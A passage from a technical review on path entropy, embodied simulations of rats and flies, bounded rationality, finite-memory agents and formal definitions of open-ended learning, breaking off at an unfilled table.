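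Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, trained a network to make a realistic simulated rat body imitate the movements of real rats. The network received the desired movement and had to produce the forces for it, a calculation known as inverse dynamics. The researchers also recorded from two brain regions involved in movement in the real rats, the sensorimotor striatum and the motor cortex. The network's internal activity predicted the activity in these regions better than any feature of the rats' movements did. In *Author Correction* (2025), they fixed a fault in how they had extracted the neural signals, which roughly doubled the number of usable striatal neurons, to 2,654, and left their conclusions unchanged.

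The result suggests that these regions calculate forces, which depend on the masses and joints of a particular body. It does not show that a model needs a body to predict brain activity, because the comparison was with features of movement, not with an equally powerful network that had no body to control.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) kept the nervous system fixed and changed the body to separate their contributions to behaviour. He simulated the complete wiring maps of two flies' nervous systems, one female and one male, as networks of about 160,000 neurons each. He connected them to simulated bodies and replaced the muscles with various motors and springs. A reflex that resists a push on a leg survived in 39 of 40 combinations of network and body.

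The networks could not make the body walk on six legs or even stay upright, so Muñoz Arias added a hand-built walking controller that took commands from a few of the simulated neurons. With this controller, the body largely determined the speed. The fly walked at 11 to 14 millimetres per second with the simplest actuators and at about 5 with simulated muscles, which did half as much work per millimetre. These figures describe the controller and the body together, because the test did not use the neurons that normally drive the leg muscles.

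Added controllers can also mislead researchers about what produces a behaviour. Muñoz Arias rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which could find its way to a smell, and traced its success to a hand-written rule that used a single number from the neural network. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead builds the wiring map into the controller's structure.

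None of these models tests whether animals maximise path entropy. The networks that control the fly and the rat learned from an extrinsic reward for copying animals well. Researchers train them this way because, according to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, complex behaviour can emerge from exploration alone but may look unnatural.

A fly's body permits countless ways of moving that no fly uses. This is a problem for the idea that only computation and the body limit behaviour, because something else must determine which movements flies use. It could be energy costs, the wiring a fly is born with, or an objective other than entropy. One useful experiment would be to give the fly body of Vaxenburg and colleagues the occupancy objective, a realistic energy budget and no recordings to copy, and see whether it moves like a fly.

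### Can anyone list what a body can do?

So far the modeller has listed every possible action and state in advance. Roli and colleagues argue that this is impossible for a living organism. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles an environment presents to an agent with goals. A screwdriver is made for turning screws, but a person can also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, serve as a tractor chassis, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners.

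Roli and colleagues claim that an object's uses are indefinite, though not that they are infinite in number, because they depend on an organism's goals and abilities, which change as the organism discovers new uses. We also can't deduce one use from another. For example, someone who thinks of an engine block as a paperweight only needs to know that it is heavy, and its weight doesn't imply that its corners can crack a coconut.

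A computer program works with objects, properties and operations that somebody has defined, and Roli and colleagues hold that it can only combine these or deduce things from them. They compare it to a child with a box of Lego bricks, who can build a vast number of things, but only from the kinds of connection that the bricks allow. If the child also has scissors and sticky tape, nobody can list the possible parts any more. Roli and colleagues argue that organisms are like the child with the scissors. They conclude that some behaviour of organisms is beyond any algorithm, and that truly open-ended evolution can't happen in a computer simulation.

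Giving the computer a body doesn't change their conclusion. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, it may discover that the block is hard and sharp, and that it slides to the left when pushed. The robot has no way to tell which of these facts matters. If opening the coconut takes several steps, the robot may get no sign of progress until the last one, so it can't improve its method gradually.

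If they are right, a theory of path entropy has a serious problem, because calculating entropy requires a set of possible paths and their probabilities. Saying that only the body limits an animal's behaviour would also explain very little if nobody could say what the body makes possible.

López-Díaz and Gershenson, whose theory of agency appeared in June 2026, take a more moderate position. By their definition, an agent can adjust how it senses and acts within an existing repertoire, and only an open-ended agent has to rebuild the repertoire itself. They also accept models with fixed states as long as the relevant variables and rules stay the same over the period being modelled. A Markov decision process could therefore be adequate for modelling a mouse in a maze for an afternoon, but not its development from birth.

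Active inference faces a version of the same objection. Its models usually describe an organism as returning to a limited set of preferred states. Critics argue that organisms also go through changes that depend on their history and can't be undone, such as metamorphosis, and that learning a skill or using a tool can change behaviour in a similar way. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, reply that active inference could describe systems that keep forming and abandoning patterns, but acknowledge that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built such a model.

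### Listing movements instead of uses

A modeller can list the movements a body can make instead of the uses an object can have. Suppose a robot arm has seven motors with ten settings each and receives a new command ten times a second. It has ten million possible commands at each step and 10^70 possible sequences of commands per second. One or many of these sequences would put an engine block on a pile of papers, and others would swing a coconut against the block's corner. The list includes these sequences even if nobody has thought of either use. Path entropy is well defined over such sequences, so we can calculate it in principle even if the block has indefinitely many uses.

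This answers the objection about listing, but it doesn't explain how an agent finds the useful sequences. Suppose cracking the coconut takes five correct moves in a row, with 20 options for each and no sign of progress along the way. Trying all 3.2 million combinations at one per second would take 37 days. If it took ten correct moves, trying every combination would take more than 300,000 years.

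Animals face a search of the same size. Roli and colleagues mention crows and chimpanzees that solve problems of this kind, and they say that organisms can give meaning to what they encounter. But they don't describe a mechanism that would shorten the search, so this difficulty doesn't yet distinguish animals from robots.

A list of movements may also have to change when an animal's body changes. A caterpillar, for example, has no wings to move. The modeller could put the movements of the caterpillar and the butterfly on one list, but only by knowing beforehand that the caterpillar will grow wings. This is not a problem for a robot whose parts never change, but for a growing animal it supports López-Díaz and Gershenson's view that a fixed list works only for a limited time.

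### Categories that nobody listed

A general-purpose computer can also form categories that its programmer never thought of. For example, a program can compare each new object with its existing groups and start a new group when the object fits none of them. If it groups objects by what happens when they hit other things, it may form a category that we would call "hard and sharp". Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, cite work by Ibeling and Icard on the formal rules for reasoning about causes when the number of variables is unknown, so a program can reason about causes without a complete list of variables.

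*Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) outlines how a robot might use such categories. Existing systems often learn affordances as picture labels from a set that someone chose beforehand. The paper proposes that a robot instead build a model of its surroundings, imagine how it could move the objects in it, and correct its guesses by trial and error. Such a robot could imagine hitting the coconut on the engine block without having a label for that use. The proposal is still a plan for future models, so it shows what a program could do in principle but not how well it would work.

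Roli and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that a deep-learning system has no explicit list of categories, but they say its algorithm and training define the categories implicitly, and its designers choose what counts as success. But if every category a program could ever form is already implicit in it, then every category a person could ever form may be implicit in the person's genes, brain and surroundings. To keep the contrast between organisms and programs, they would have to show that organisms form categories that no program could, which is what they set out to prove.

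Examples of organisms finding clever uses for things can't prove that no program could do the same. An organism discovers only finitely many uses in its lifetime, and for any finite record of behaviour, there is a program that would produce it. Roli and colleagues compare their argument with Gödel's incompleteness theorem and say that we can always extend a formal model to include a new behaviour, but will never finish doing so. They may be right, but a program can also extend its own model, and an animal doesn't finish within its lifetime either.

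Roli and colleagues also claim that nothing an artificial agent does comes from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's weights and context already contain such a history, and that the phrase seems to be a complicated way of saying "memory". The objection is fair as far as memory goes, but Roli and colleagues also mean that an organism continually makes and repairs the parts it remembers with. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that the ability to set one's own goals depends on this self-manufacture.

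Neither a long list of movements nor a program that forms new categories explains why one category should matter more to an agent than another. For an occupancy agent, part of the explanation is that a place where it can recharge its battery affects how many paths it has left. But a designer gave it both the battery and the objective. To test whether a system's needs are its own, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose interrupting something it depends on and checking whether it restores that thing or finds a substitute without outside help. A cell can often do this, but a conventional robot needs an engineer. López-Díaz and Gershenson attribute this difference to how people currently build machines, and they would count an artificial system as an agent if it maintained itself in this way and acted in anticipation of its needs.

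## How limited memory and computation constrain behaviour

Moreno-Bote and colleagues name bounded cognition, along with the body, as a limit on what an agent's objective can produce. An agent's cognition can be bounded because it has too little time to think, processes too little information, plans only a few steps ahead, or has too little memory. Some of these limits change what the agent tends to do, as well as what it can do.

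### The best program a machine can run

A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, given what it has observed. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that no real agent can do this in a complicated world, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

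They propose a standard called bounded optimality, which compares programs instead of actions. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected reward when machine M runs program l in environment E. The best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E)

where the maximum is over all programs that M can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess, even if nobody knows which one.

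The best program depends on the machine that runs it. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has to make a decision before a deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. It has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. The 7-second rule has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so it scores 0.21 on average, while the 5-second rule scores 0.25, the highest of the three. If the machine ran twice as fast, the 7-second rule would average 0.455 and the 5-second rule only 0.375, so the faster machine should use a different rule even though its objective is the same.

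This fits the picture of bounded cognition as a boundary, and the definition works just as well if the reward is path entropy. But limits can also make new behaviour worthwhile. Russell and Subramanian mention a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If two players with unlimited minds play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray. But if each player is a machine whose number of states is finite and less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

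### A price on leaving a default

Another approach limits information instead of time. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) assumes that an agent has a default policy, Q, and pays a cost for moving to a different policy, P. The agent maximises

Σ P(a) U(a) − λ Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

where U(a) is the reward for action a. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, and λ is the price of one nat of it. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) gives the solution:

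P(a) = Q(a) exp(U(a)/λ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent behaves like a perfectly rational one if the penalty for using information is close to zero, and follows its default if the penalty is extremely large.

Suppose a mouse can get two drops of water on the left or one on the right. Its default is to flip a coin, and each nat of information it uses to depart from that default reduces its payoff by the equivalent of one drop. It will turn left 73% of the time, just like the mouse that valued variety for its own sake. This is because, when the default is a coin flip, subtracting the information penalty is the same as adding a bonus for entropy, up to a constant. A mouse that keeps visiting the poorer dish may therefore like variety, or choosing the better dish every time may take more information processing than the extra water is worth.

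Practice could help show whether a mouse varies its choices because its processing is limited or because it likes variety. Suppose that each day's default is the policy the mouse followed the day before. If limited processing causes the variability, the mouse's odds of turning left will grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every day. After ten days it will turn right about once in 22,000 visits. A mouse that likes variety will still turn right 27% of the time. So if an animal's variability fades as a task becomes familiar, limited processing is the better explanation.

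The formula is a rough measure of mental effort at best. If the default is a coin flip, a mouse that always turns left scores ln 2 nats (one bit) at every visit, while a mouse that turns at random scores zero. In a real brain, always turning left may well be easier than making a random choice each time.

### Planning deep or wide

An agent that considers b actions at each of d steps has to compare b^d sequences of actions. If it can compare about a million, it can look six steps ahead with ten actions per step, or about 20 steps ahead with two. Russell and Subramanian mention that limits on lookahead have proved useful in chess programs, but regard these limits as engineering tricks that lack a theory.

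Such limits can have a large effect on an agent that maximises path entropy. In the earlier hallway example, one door leads to a room with two safe actions, one to a room with four safe actions and one to a room with ten fatal actions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and unlimited planning, an occupancy agent enters the fatal room 0.003% of the time. If it counts only the first choice it will have after going through a door, it enters the fatal room 60% of the time. This falls to 36% if it counts two choices, 4% if it counts five and 0.2% if it counts ten.

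Limited breadth leads to a different mistake. If the agent can consider only two actions in any room, the two safe rooms seem equally good, so it enters each about half the time. It still almost always avoids the fatal one. This agent loses some variety by planning narrowly, but it would probably die if it planned only a step or two ahead.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour can carry about 10 bits of information per second. They start with a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this means the typist's next second of typing could be any one of about 1,000 different strings.

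Finger speed doesn't seem to be the main limit on how quickly people can act on information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a person studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, so the rate for perception alone was 11.8 bits per second. These competitors usually spend about as long looking as moving, which suggests that perception and movement have similar speeds. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at 17.7 bits per second, and the record for binary digits at 4.9.

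The figure of about 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude, since Zheng and Meister's own list includes 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 is far below the roughly one billion bits per second that they estimate the senses take in, and they say this gap is largely unexplained.

The estimate counts only differences that matter to a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder, blinking or twitching a muscle doesn't. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking.

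For this reason, 10 bits per second is not an upper limit on a person's path entropy. An occupancy agent gets credit for any unpredictable twitch that the modeller lists as an action. The robot arm with seven motors can produce up to 233 bits per second by moving at random, although nearly all of that would count as noise in Zheng and Meister's method. The estimate is more relevant if open-ended behaviour has to consist of choices that make a difference. At that rate, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years would make about 17 billion bits of such choices, or about two gigabytes. That is enough to distinguish far more possible lives than people could ever live.

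### When a finite system has to repeat

A deterministic system with limited memory must eventually repeat itself if nothing outside affects it. If it has n bits of state, it starts repeating within 2^n steps. An agent with a deterministic policy and its world together form such a system if the world has no randomness.

A closed, deterministic agent with 10 bits of memory must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. With 300 bits, less than it takes to store this sentence as text, the limit is about 10^90 steps. Any such agent with finite memory must therefore repeat itself eventually, but even a small memory can let it avoid repetition for longer than anyone could watch.

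Most systems repeat well before this limit. If each state's successor is picked at random, a 10-bit system repeats after about 40 steps on average and a 300-bit system after about 10^45. At a billion steps per second, the 300-bit system would still take about 10^18 times the age of the universe to repeat.

Avoiding repetition is also a very low standard. A 300-bit counter that adds one at every step takes the full 10^90 steps to repeat, but it only counts. A mouse with one bit of memory can avoid falling into a cycle for ever if it flips a coin to choose its turns, or if it turns left and right to follow a light whose movements never fall into a cycle. Almost all the variety then comes from the coin or the light rather than the mouse's memory.

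### Outlasting an isolated system

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, use the repetition limit to test whether a system is open-ended. They divide the system into an "organism" and an "environment" and work out the longest time the organism could go without repeating if it were isolated and followed a fixed rule. The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states, or the rules it follows, go longer than that without repeating. It shows innovation if no isolated organism with a fixed rule could produce its sequence of states. Adams and colleagues call a system open-ended if it meets both conditions.

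They tried this on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. An isolated row of w cells must repeat an earlier state within 2^w steps.

The researchers tested three ways of changing the organism's rule at every step. In the state-dependent version, they flipped the rule's output for each three-cell pattern that was at least as common in the organism as in the environment. In the second version, the environment alone determined the rule. In the third, each part of the rule flipped at random with a probability of one half. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both conditions.

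| Organism's width | Longest isolated run (steps) | State-dependent, environment of equal width | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Rule set by environment | Random rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 128 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.0005 |

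Adams and colleagues conclude that only the state-dependent version keeps producing open-ended behaviour as organisms grow, and that larger environments help. They found no successes for the other two versions at a width of eight. The steep fall in the last two columns is clear, but five very small widths are not much evidence for a trend in the state-dependent version, where even the best column fell from 28% to 5%.

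Organisms that carry their rule from one step to the next may also have an advantage in the comparison. An organism three cells wide that does so has eight more bits of memory, giving it 2,048 possible states instead of 8. Some of the apparent benefit of an environment might come from this extra memory. Adams and colleagues cite a closed automaton that changes its own rules and still fails the test, so the extra memory isn't always enough.

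"Unbounded" here means only that the organism goes longer without repeating than its isolated counterpart could. The whole system is still finite. In the state-dependent version with seven cells each for the organism and the environment, the whole system has 22 bits of state and must repeat within about four million steps unless something random disturbs it. Showing that a 300-bit agent passes the test could take up to 10^90 steps, so the test is useless for most real agents. Adams and colleagues suggest measuring innovation instead when the limit is too long to observe. But in two of the three versions, more than 99% of their runs were innovative, so requiring innovation alone excludes very little.

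### What no algorithm can predict

A system whose memory can grow without limit never has to repeat. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) ask whether the complexity of deterministic systems of this kind can keep rising. They start from algorithmic complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it also receives y.

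A counter that runs through all the whole numbers reaches ever higher values of Kolmogorov complexity (K), so rising complexity alone isn't enough to make a system open-ended. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore define strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls back far. They also use measures that give random strings a low score. One of these, sophistication, splits an object's description into a program that captures its structure and an input that supplies the random details, and counts only the length of the program.

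Under one definition, a system with current state M is adapted to its environment E if K(E|M), the length of the shortest program that computes E from M, is below some small number of bits. For instance, an animal is adapted if a short program can compute the location of food from the animal's state. The environment may keep changing, so the system may become adapted, stop being adapted and adapt again infinitely often.

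Their main theorem is that if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can list the times at which they occur. If such an algorithm existed, we could describe each adapted state by giving the algorithm and a number, such as "the 5,000th". The algorithm is the same for every state, and a random number adds no structure. Sophistication would therefore stay nearly constant across infinitely many of the adapted states, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps rising. The theorem also implies that any algorithm can identify only finitely many of the times.

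The result seems to be even more restrictive than Hernández-Orozco and colleagues suggest. If a computer can simulate both the system and its environment, it could try every short program on every state and record each time at which one of them reproduces the environment. This search would eventually find every adapted time, which the theorem forbids. So it appears that a system cannot be strongly open-ended if a computer can simulate both it and its environment. The paper's only example fits this conclusion. It is a sequence of programs that run for longer and longer before they stop, and finding the next one requires solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

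None of this applies directly to a finite agent, because the proofs assume infinitely many possible states. A finite agent's complexity still can't rise for ever, because no state of an n-bit memory can have a complexity of much more than n bits. Its surroundings could keep growing more complex, for example if it keeps writing things down, but then the notes count as part of its memory.

### A world bigger than the agent

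Finite memory may also be a reason to keep learning. According to the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton discussed in 2024, the world is much bigger than the agent, so the agent can't store the best fixed policy and does better to keep updating an approximate one.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a city with 1,000 streets and can remember 50 of them. Each week, all its deliveries are in a different district of 50 streets. If the robot learns one district and then stops learning, it will have the right map in one week out of 20. If it overwrites its map every week, it will have the right one most of the time. Overwriting helps only because deliveries stay in one district for a week. If each delivery went to a random street, the robot would know the way to 5% of them however often it changed its map.

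*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a policy that gives the probability of each action in each internal state, and a fixed rule for updating the state after each action and observation. The internal state includes everything that can change inside the agent, such as its memories and neural network weights, so learning is just moving from one internal state to another.

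Abel and colleagues then define an agent's minimal size at time t as the smallest number of states needed to reproduce its behaviour from then on. They say its behaviour has converged when its minimal size stops falling. A mouse that has learned always to turn left has a minimal size of one, however large its brain is. A bounded agent's minimal size is a whole number that never rises and can't fall below one, so it must eventually stop falling. The behaviour of every bounded agent therefore converges by this definition.

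An agent can converge in this sense and still adapt forever. Suppose a dish of food is on the left or the right and changes sides with probability 0.1 between visits. A mouse that remembers where the food was last time and goes there finds it on 90% of visits, while a mouse that always goes left finds it on half of them. The first mouse always needs two states, one for each side. It keeps adjusting where it goes as the food moves, using the same rule throughout.

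Abel and colleagues also define convergence in performance. They compare the reward an agent can expect from then on each time it returns to the same internal state. The largest difference between visits is the distortion, which also never rises over time and approaches a limit. If the limit is zero, the agent's state contains everything that matters for its future reward. If not, the agent keeps meeting situations that it can't tell apart but that differ in expected reward. They prove that this can happen even in an ordinary Markov decision process if the agent can't fully represent the process. Distortion above zero is a reasonable sign that the world is too big for the agent, though it doesn't show that more learning would help.

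### An agent simulated inside its world

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to make the big world hypothesis true by construction. Most experiments on continual learning restrict the agent artificially, for example by capping its memory. Lewandowski and colleagues instead put the agent inside the environment, so the environment is always larger than the agent.

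Lewandowski and colleagues give Conway's Game of Life as an example of a suitable environment. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. With the right starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation, so it can simulate an agent. The agent is a finite group of cells. Some hold its inputs, some its outputs and the rest its internal state, and the grid's ordinary rules update them all. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is equivalent to a policy with a memory acting in a world it can only partly observe. Because its memory is finite, there are always sequences of behaviour it can't produce.

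They then propose a goal for the agent, which they call interactivity. Let "past" be the full record of the agent's observations and actions so far, and "future" the record of its next T steps:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

This is the number of bits by which knowing the past shortens the description of the future. It is high only if the future is complex on its own but predictable from the past. Definitions that require novelty and learnability for an observer combine similar conditions, but here the agent's past replaces the observer. The table gives rough values for a mouse's next 10,000 turns.

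| What the mouse does | Description without the past | Description with the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | a few bits | a few bits | about 0 |
| Flips a coin at every junction | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits | about 0 |
| Repeats a random list of 1,000 turns | 1,000 bits | a few bits | about 1,000 bits |

The coin-flipping mouse has the highest path entropy of the three and almost no interactivity, so the two objectives favour very different behaviour. But the last row is a problem for the claim that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, because a mouse that repeats the same memorised list for ever scores well without ever adapting.

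### How capacity limits interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity, C, which we can count in bits of memory. Interactivity can't be more than K(future), because K(future | past) is never negative, and K(future) can't be much more than C, because a description of the agent is enough to reproduce what it does.

For the lower limit, they describe an agent that uses a fraction α of its capacity to simulate a smaller agent and the rest to store its recent history. It goes through every possible future of T steps and picks the action that leads to the one with the best balance of complexity and predictability. This gives

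αC − constant < highest interactivity ≤ C + constant

An agent with more memory can therefore reach a higher level, but no finite agent can raise its interactivity for ever.

The upper limit seems to need an extra assumption. The record includes what the agent observes as well as what it does, and we can't work out what it will observe from a description of the agent alone. Suppose a light keeps repeating a random on-off pattern a million steps long, and a mouse with almost no memory turns left when the light is on. After one full cycle, we can predict the next million steps from the record, so the interactivity is about a million bits. The proof works if the agent produces the whole record itself.

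Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning. In this part of the proof, an agent has stopped learning when its internal state no longer changes. The mouse with the memorised list is still learning by this standard, because it has to keep track of its place in the list. The theorem therefore shows that a changing memory is useful, but not that the agent has to keep discovering things.

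### Surprising a frozen copy of oneself

No algorithm can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace description lengths with prediction errors. The agent has a predictor, which estimates the discounted sum of its future observations and actions. At each step:

1. The agent uses its current policy to imagine a short sequence of future actions.
2. A frozen copy of the predictor makes predictions along this sequence, and the agent adds up the squares of its errors.
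3. Another copy goes through the same sequence but learns from each error as it goes.
4. The approximate interactivity is the frozen copy's total minus the learning copy's total, and the agent adjusts its policy to increase this difference.

Suppose the frozen copy's errors on three steps are 3, 3 and 3, and the learning copy's are 3, 2 and 1. The squared errors total 27 and 14, so the agent scores 13. It scores nothing for behaviour that is already predictable, because neither copy makes errors, and little or nothing for noise, because learning doesn't help. To keep scoring, the agent has to keep finding behaviour that it can't predict yet but can quickly learn to predict.

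The approximation measures something different from the original definition, and may be better for this purpose. The definition compares a description that uses the past with one that doesn't, whereas the frozen predictor already contains what the agent has learned so far. Once the predictor has learned the mouse's list of 1,000 turns, the mouse scores zero until it does something else. If the predictor stops changing, the score is zero by definition. If the policy stops changing, the predictor may learn all there is to learn about it, and the score then falls towards zero.

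Lewandowski and colleagues tested this with an agent that had no external environment. It observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and planned ten steps ahead. The predictor was always linear, so it could only multiply its inputs by constants and add them up. The policy was a network of several layers, which were either linear too or used ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and so let a network represent curved relationships.

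The deep linear policy maintained its interactivity. Its actions formed waves that kept changing shape, so a fixed linear predictor could predict them only briefly, and only a predictor that kept learning could continue to do so. The deep ReLU policy collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

ReLU networks can represent everything that linear ones can and much more, so the result shows that a larger range of possible behaviour doesn't guarantee continued adaptation. But the result may depend on the set-up. A linear policy is probably easier for a linear predictor to learn. Lewandowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their training method can be unstable, because planning ten steps with a four-layer network is like training a 40-layer network, and that this instability could partly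 explain the difference.

The benefit of depth also differs somewhat from the benefit of capacity that the theorem describes. A stack of linear layers can compute exactly the same functions as a single linear layer, provided none of them is too narrow, so extra layers don't give the policy any new behaviour. They do change how fast the policy can move from one linear rule to another, and Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the improvement to this.

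The test was easy to control because it had no external environment, so the agent itself created everything it had to learn. For the same reason, the test can't show whether an agent in a big world does best if it never stops learning. The agent had no surroundings to learn about and no energy to run out of, and its waves served only to cause prediction errors in a frozen copy of its own predictor. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using interactivity as an extra reward in ordinary environments, where the agent would also have to learn a model of its surroundings. An agent in such a test could lose food or time by chasing new patterns, and researchers could compare it with one that stopped learning early.

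## Formal definitions of open-endedness

An agent that seeks interactivity has to keep changing its behaviour, but whether that makes it open-ended depends on the definition. Moreno-Bote and colleagues use the term "open-ended" without defining it formally. Three other groups have proposed definitions precise enough to test on simple examples, but these definitions differ even on whether an agent that only counts is open-ended.

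### Something new, for ever

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, note that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, but very few tried to define it. Earlier attempts combined several properties, such as autonomy and intrinsic motivation, and Sigaud and colleagues wanted to isolate one. Their definition applies to a process, meaning anything that generates "tokens" over time, such as observations, goals, policies or whole trajectories. An observer, which may be a person or an algorithm, decides whether a token is new. A process is open-ended for an observer if, for any time t, it will generate a token after t that the observer finds new.

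Such a process must generate infinitely many different tokens, because however many it has generated so far, it must later generate one that differs from them all. This proof assumes that the observer remembers every earlier token. An observer who forgets could repeatedly find the same few tokens new.

The definition requires more than endless adaptation. The mouse that follows its food from side to side adapts for ever, but it only goes left or right. Sigaud and colleagues make the same point about agents that switch for ever among a fixed set of policies.

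Whether a finite agent passes depends mostly on what counts as a token. If a token is a single turn or a run of ten turns, the coin-flipping mouse will eventually produce every possible token. But if a token is the mouse's whole history, every token is new because it is longer than the one before. By that standard, a mouse that always turns left is also open-ended, since its history after 1,000 turns differs from its history after 999.

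Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that trivial processes can meet their definition. One example is an agent whose goal is to count to N, with N rising forever. Another is an agent that aims for ever higher speeds that approach its top speed but never reach it. The second example meets the definition only if the observer has perfect precision. Suppose the top speed is 10 metres per second and each new goal halves the remaining gap, so the goals are 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on. An observer who can only detect differences of a centimetre per second will stop seeing new goals after about ten.

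They suggest two ways to exclude such cases. The observer can demand tokens that are "substantially" new, or the definition can require the process to generate new kinds of goals as well as new goals. They admit that the new kinds of goals could also be trivial, and that the definition doesn't require the agent to get better at anything.

A real agent also dies, so it can't generate tokens for ever. Sigaud and colleagues therefore propose plotting the number of new goals against time and judging whether the curve would keep rising if the agent lived for ever. This could easily mislead, because the curve for a robot that can perform a million distinguishable movements and discovers ten a day would rise in a straight line for about 270 years before going flat.

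### Novel and learnable

Television static can keep showing pictures that nobody has seen before. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to exclude it by adding a second condition. In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or academic papers. An observer sees the artifacts up to time t and uses them to predict the artifact at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction, and E its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets both conditions:

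- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all earlier times t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty requires that every artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict for an observer who stopped learning at time t. Learnability requires that each additional artifact the observer sees improves its predictions of all later artifacts.

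Hughes and colleagues apply this definition to two televisions. The first shows uniform noise. They say it is learnable, because the observer can learn the distribution of the noise, but that it loses its novelty once the observer has done so. Under the formula, however, this television was never novel, because all later pictures are equally hard to predict for an observer who stops learning at time t. The second television is repeatedly switched to a channel with a random new distribution. Each switch may bring novelty, but the television isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

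Learnability is a strict condition because it must hold for every artifact. Hughes and colleagues' informal example of an open-ended system is a research lab whose papers increasingly surprise a student elsewhere, although reading the earlier papers helps the student predict later ones. Under the formal definition, the lab would not count as open-ended if it published even one paper that didn't help predict some later one.

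### Aimless wandering passes

Although a productive lab may fail, a random walk passes. Hughes and colleagues do not work through this case, but the calculation is short. Suppose an animal moves one unit left or right along an endless line at each step, with equal probability, and the observer wants to predict its position. The best guess is always the animal's last known position. Each step adds 1 to the expected squared error, so

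E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

The error grows without limit as T moves further away, so the walk is novel. The error shrinks by 1 with every step the observer sees, so the walk is also learnable. The animal therefore counts as open-ended, although it only flips a coin and adds up the results.

The table applies the same test to four other processes, assuming the observer knows the rule behind each one. The number of steps ahead, T − t, is written as n. In the third row, the animal goes a tenth of the way back to a central point before taking each random step. The last column applies Sigaud and colleagues' definition, with each outcome or position as a token.

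| Process | Expected squared error | At n = 1, 10 and 100 | Novel and learnable? | Always something new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
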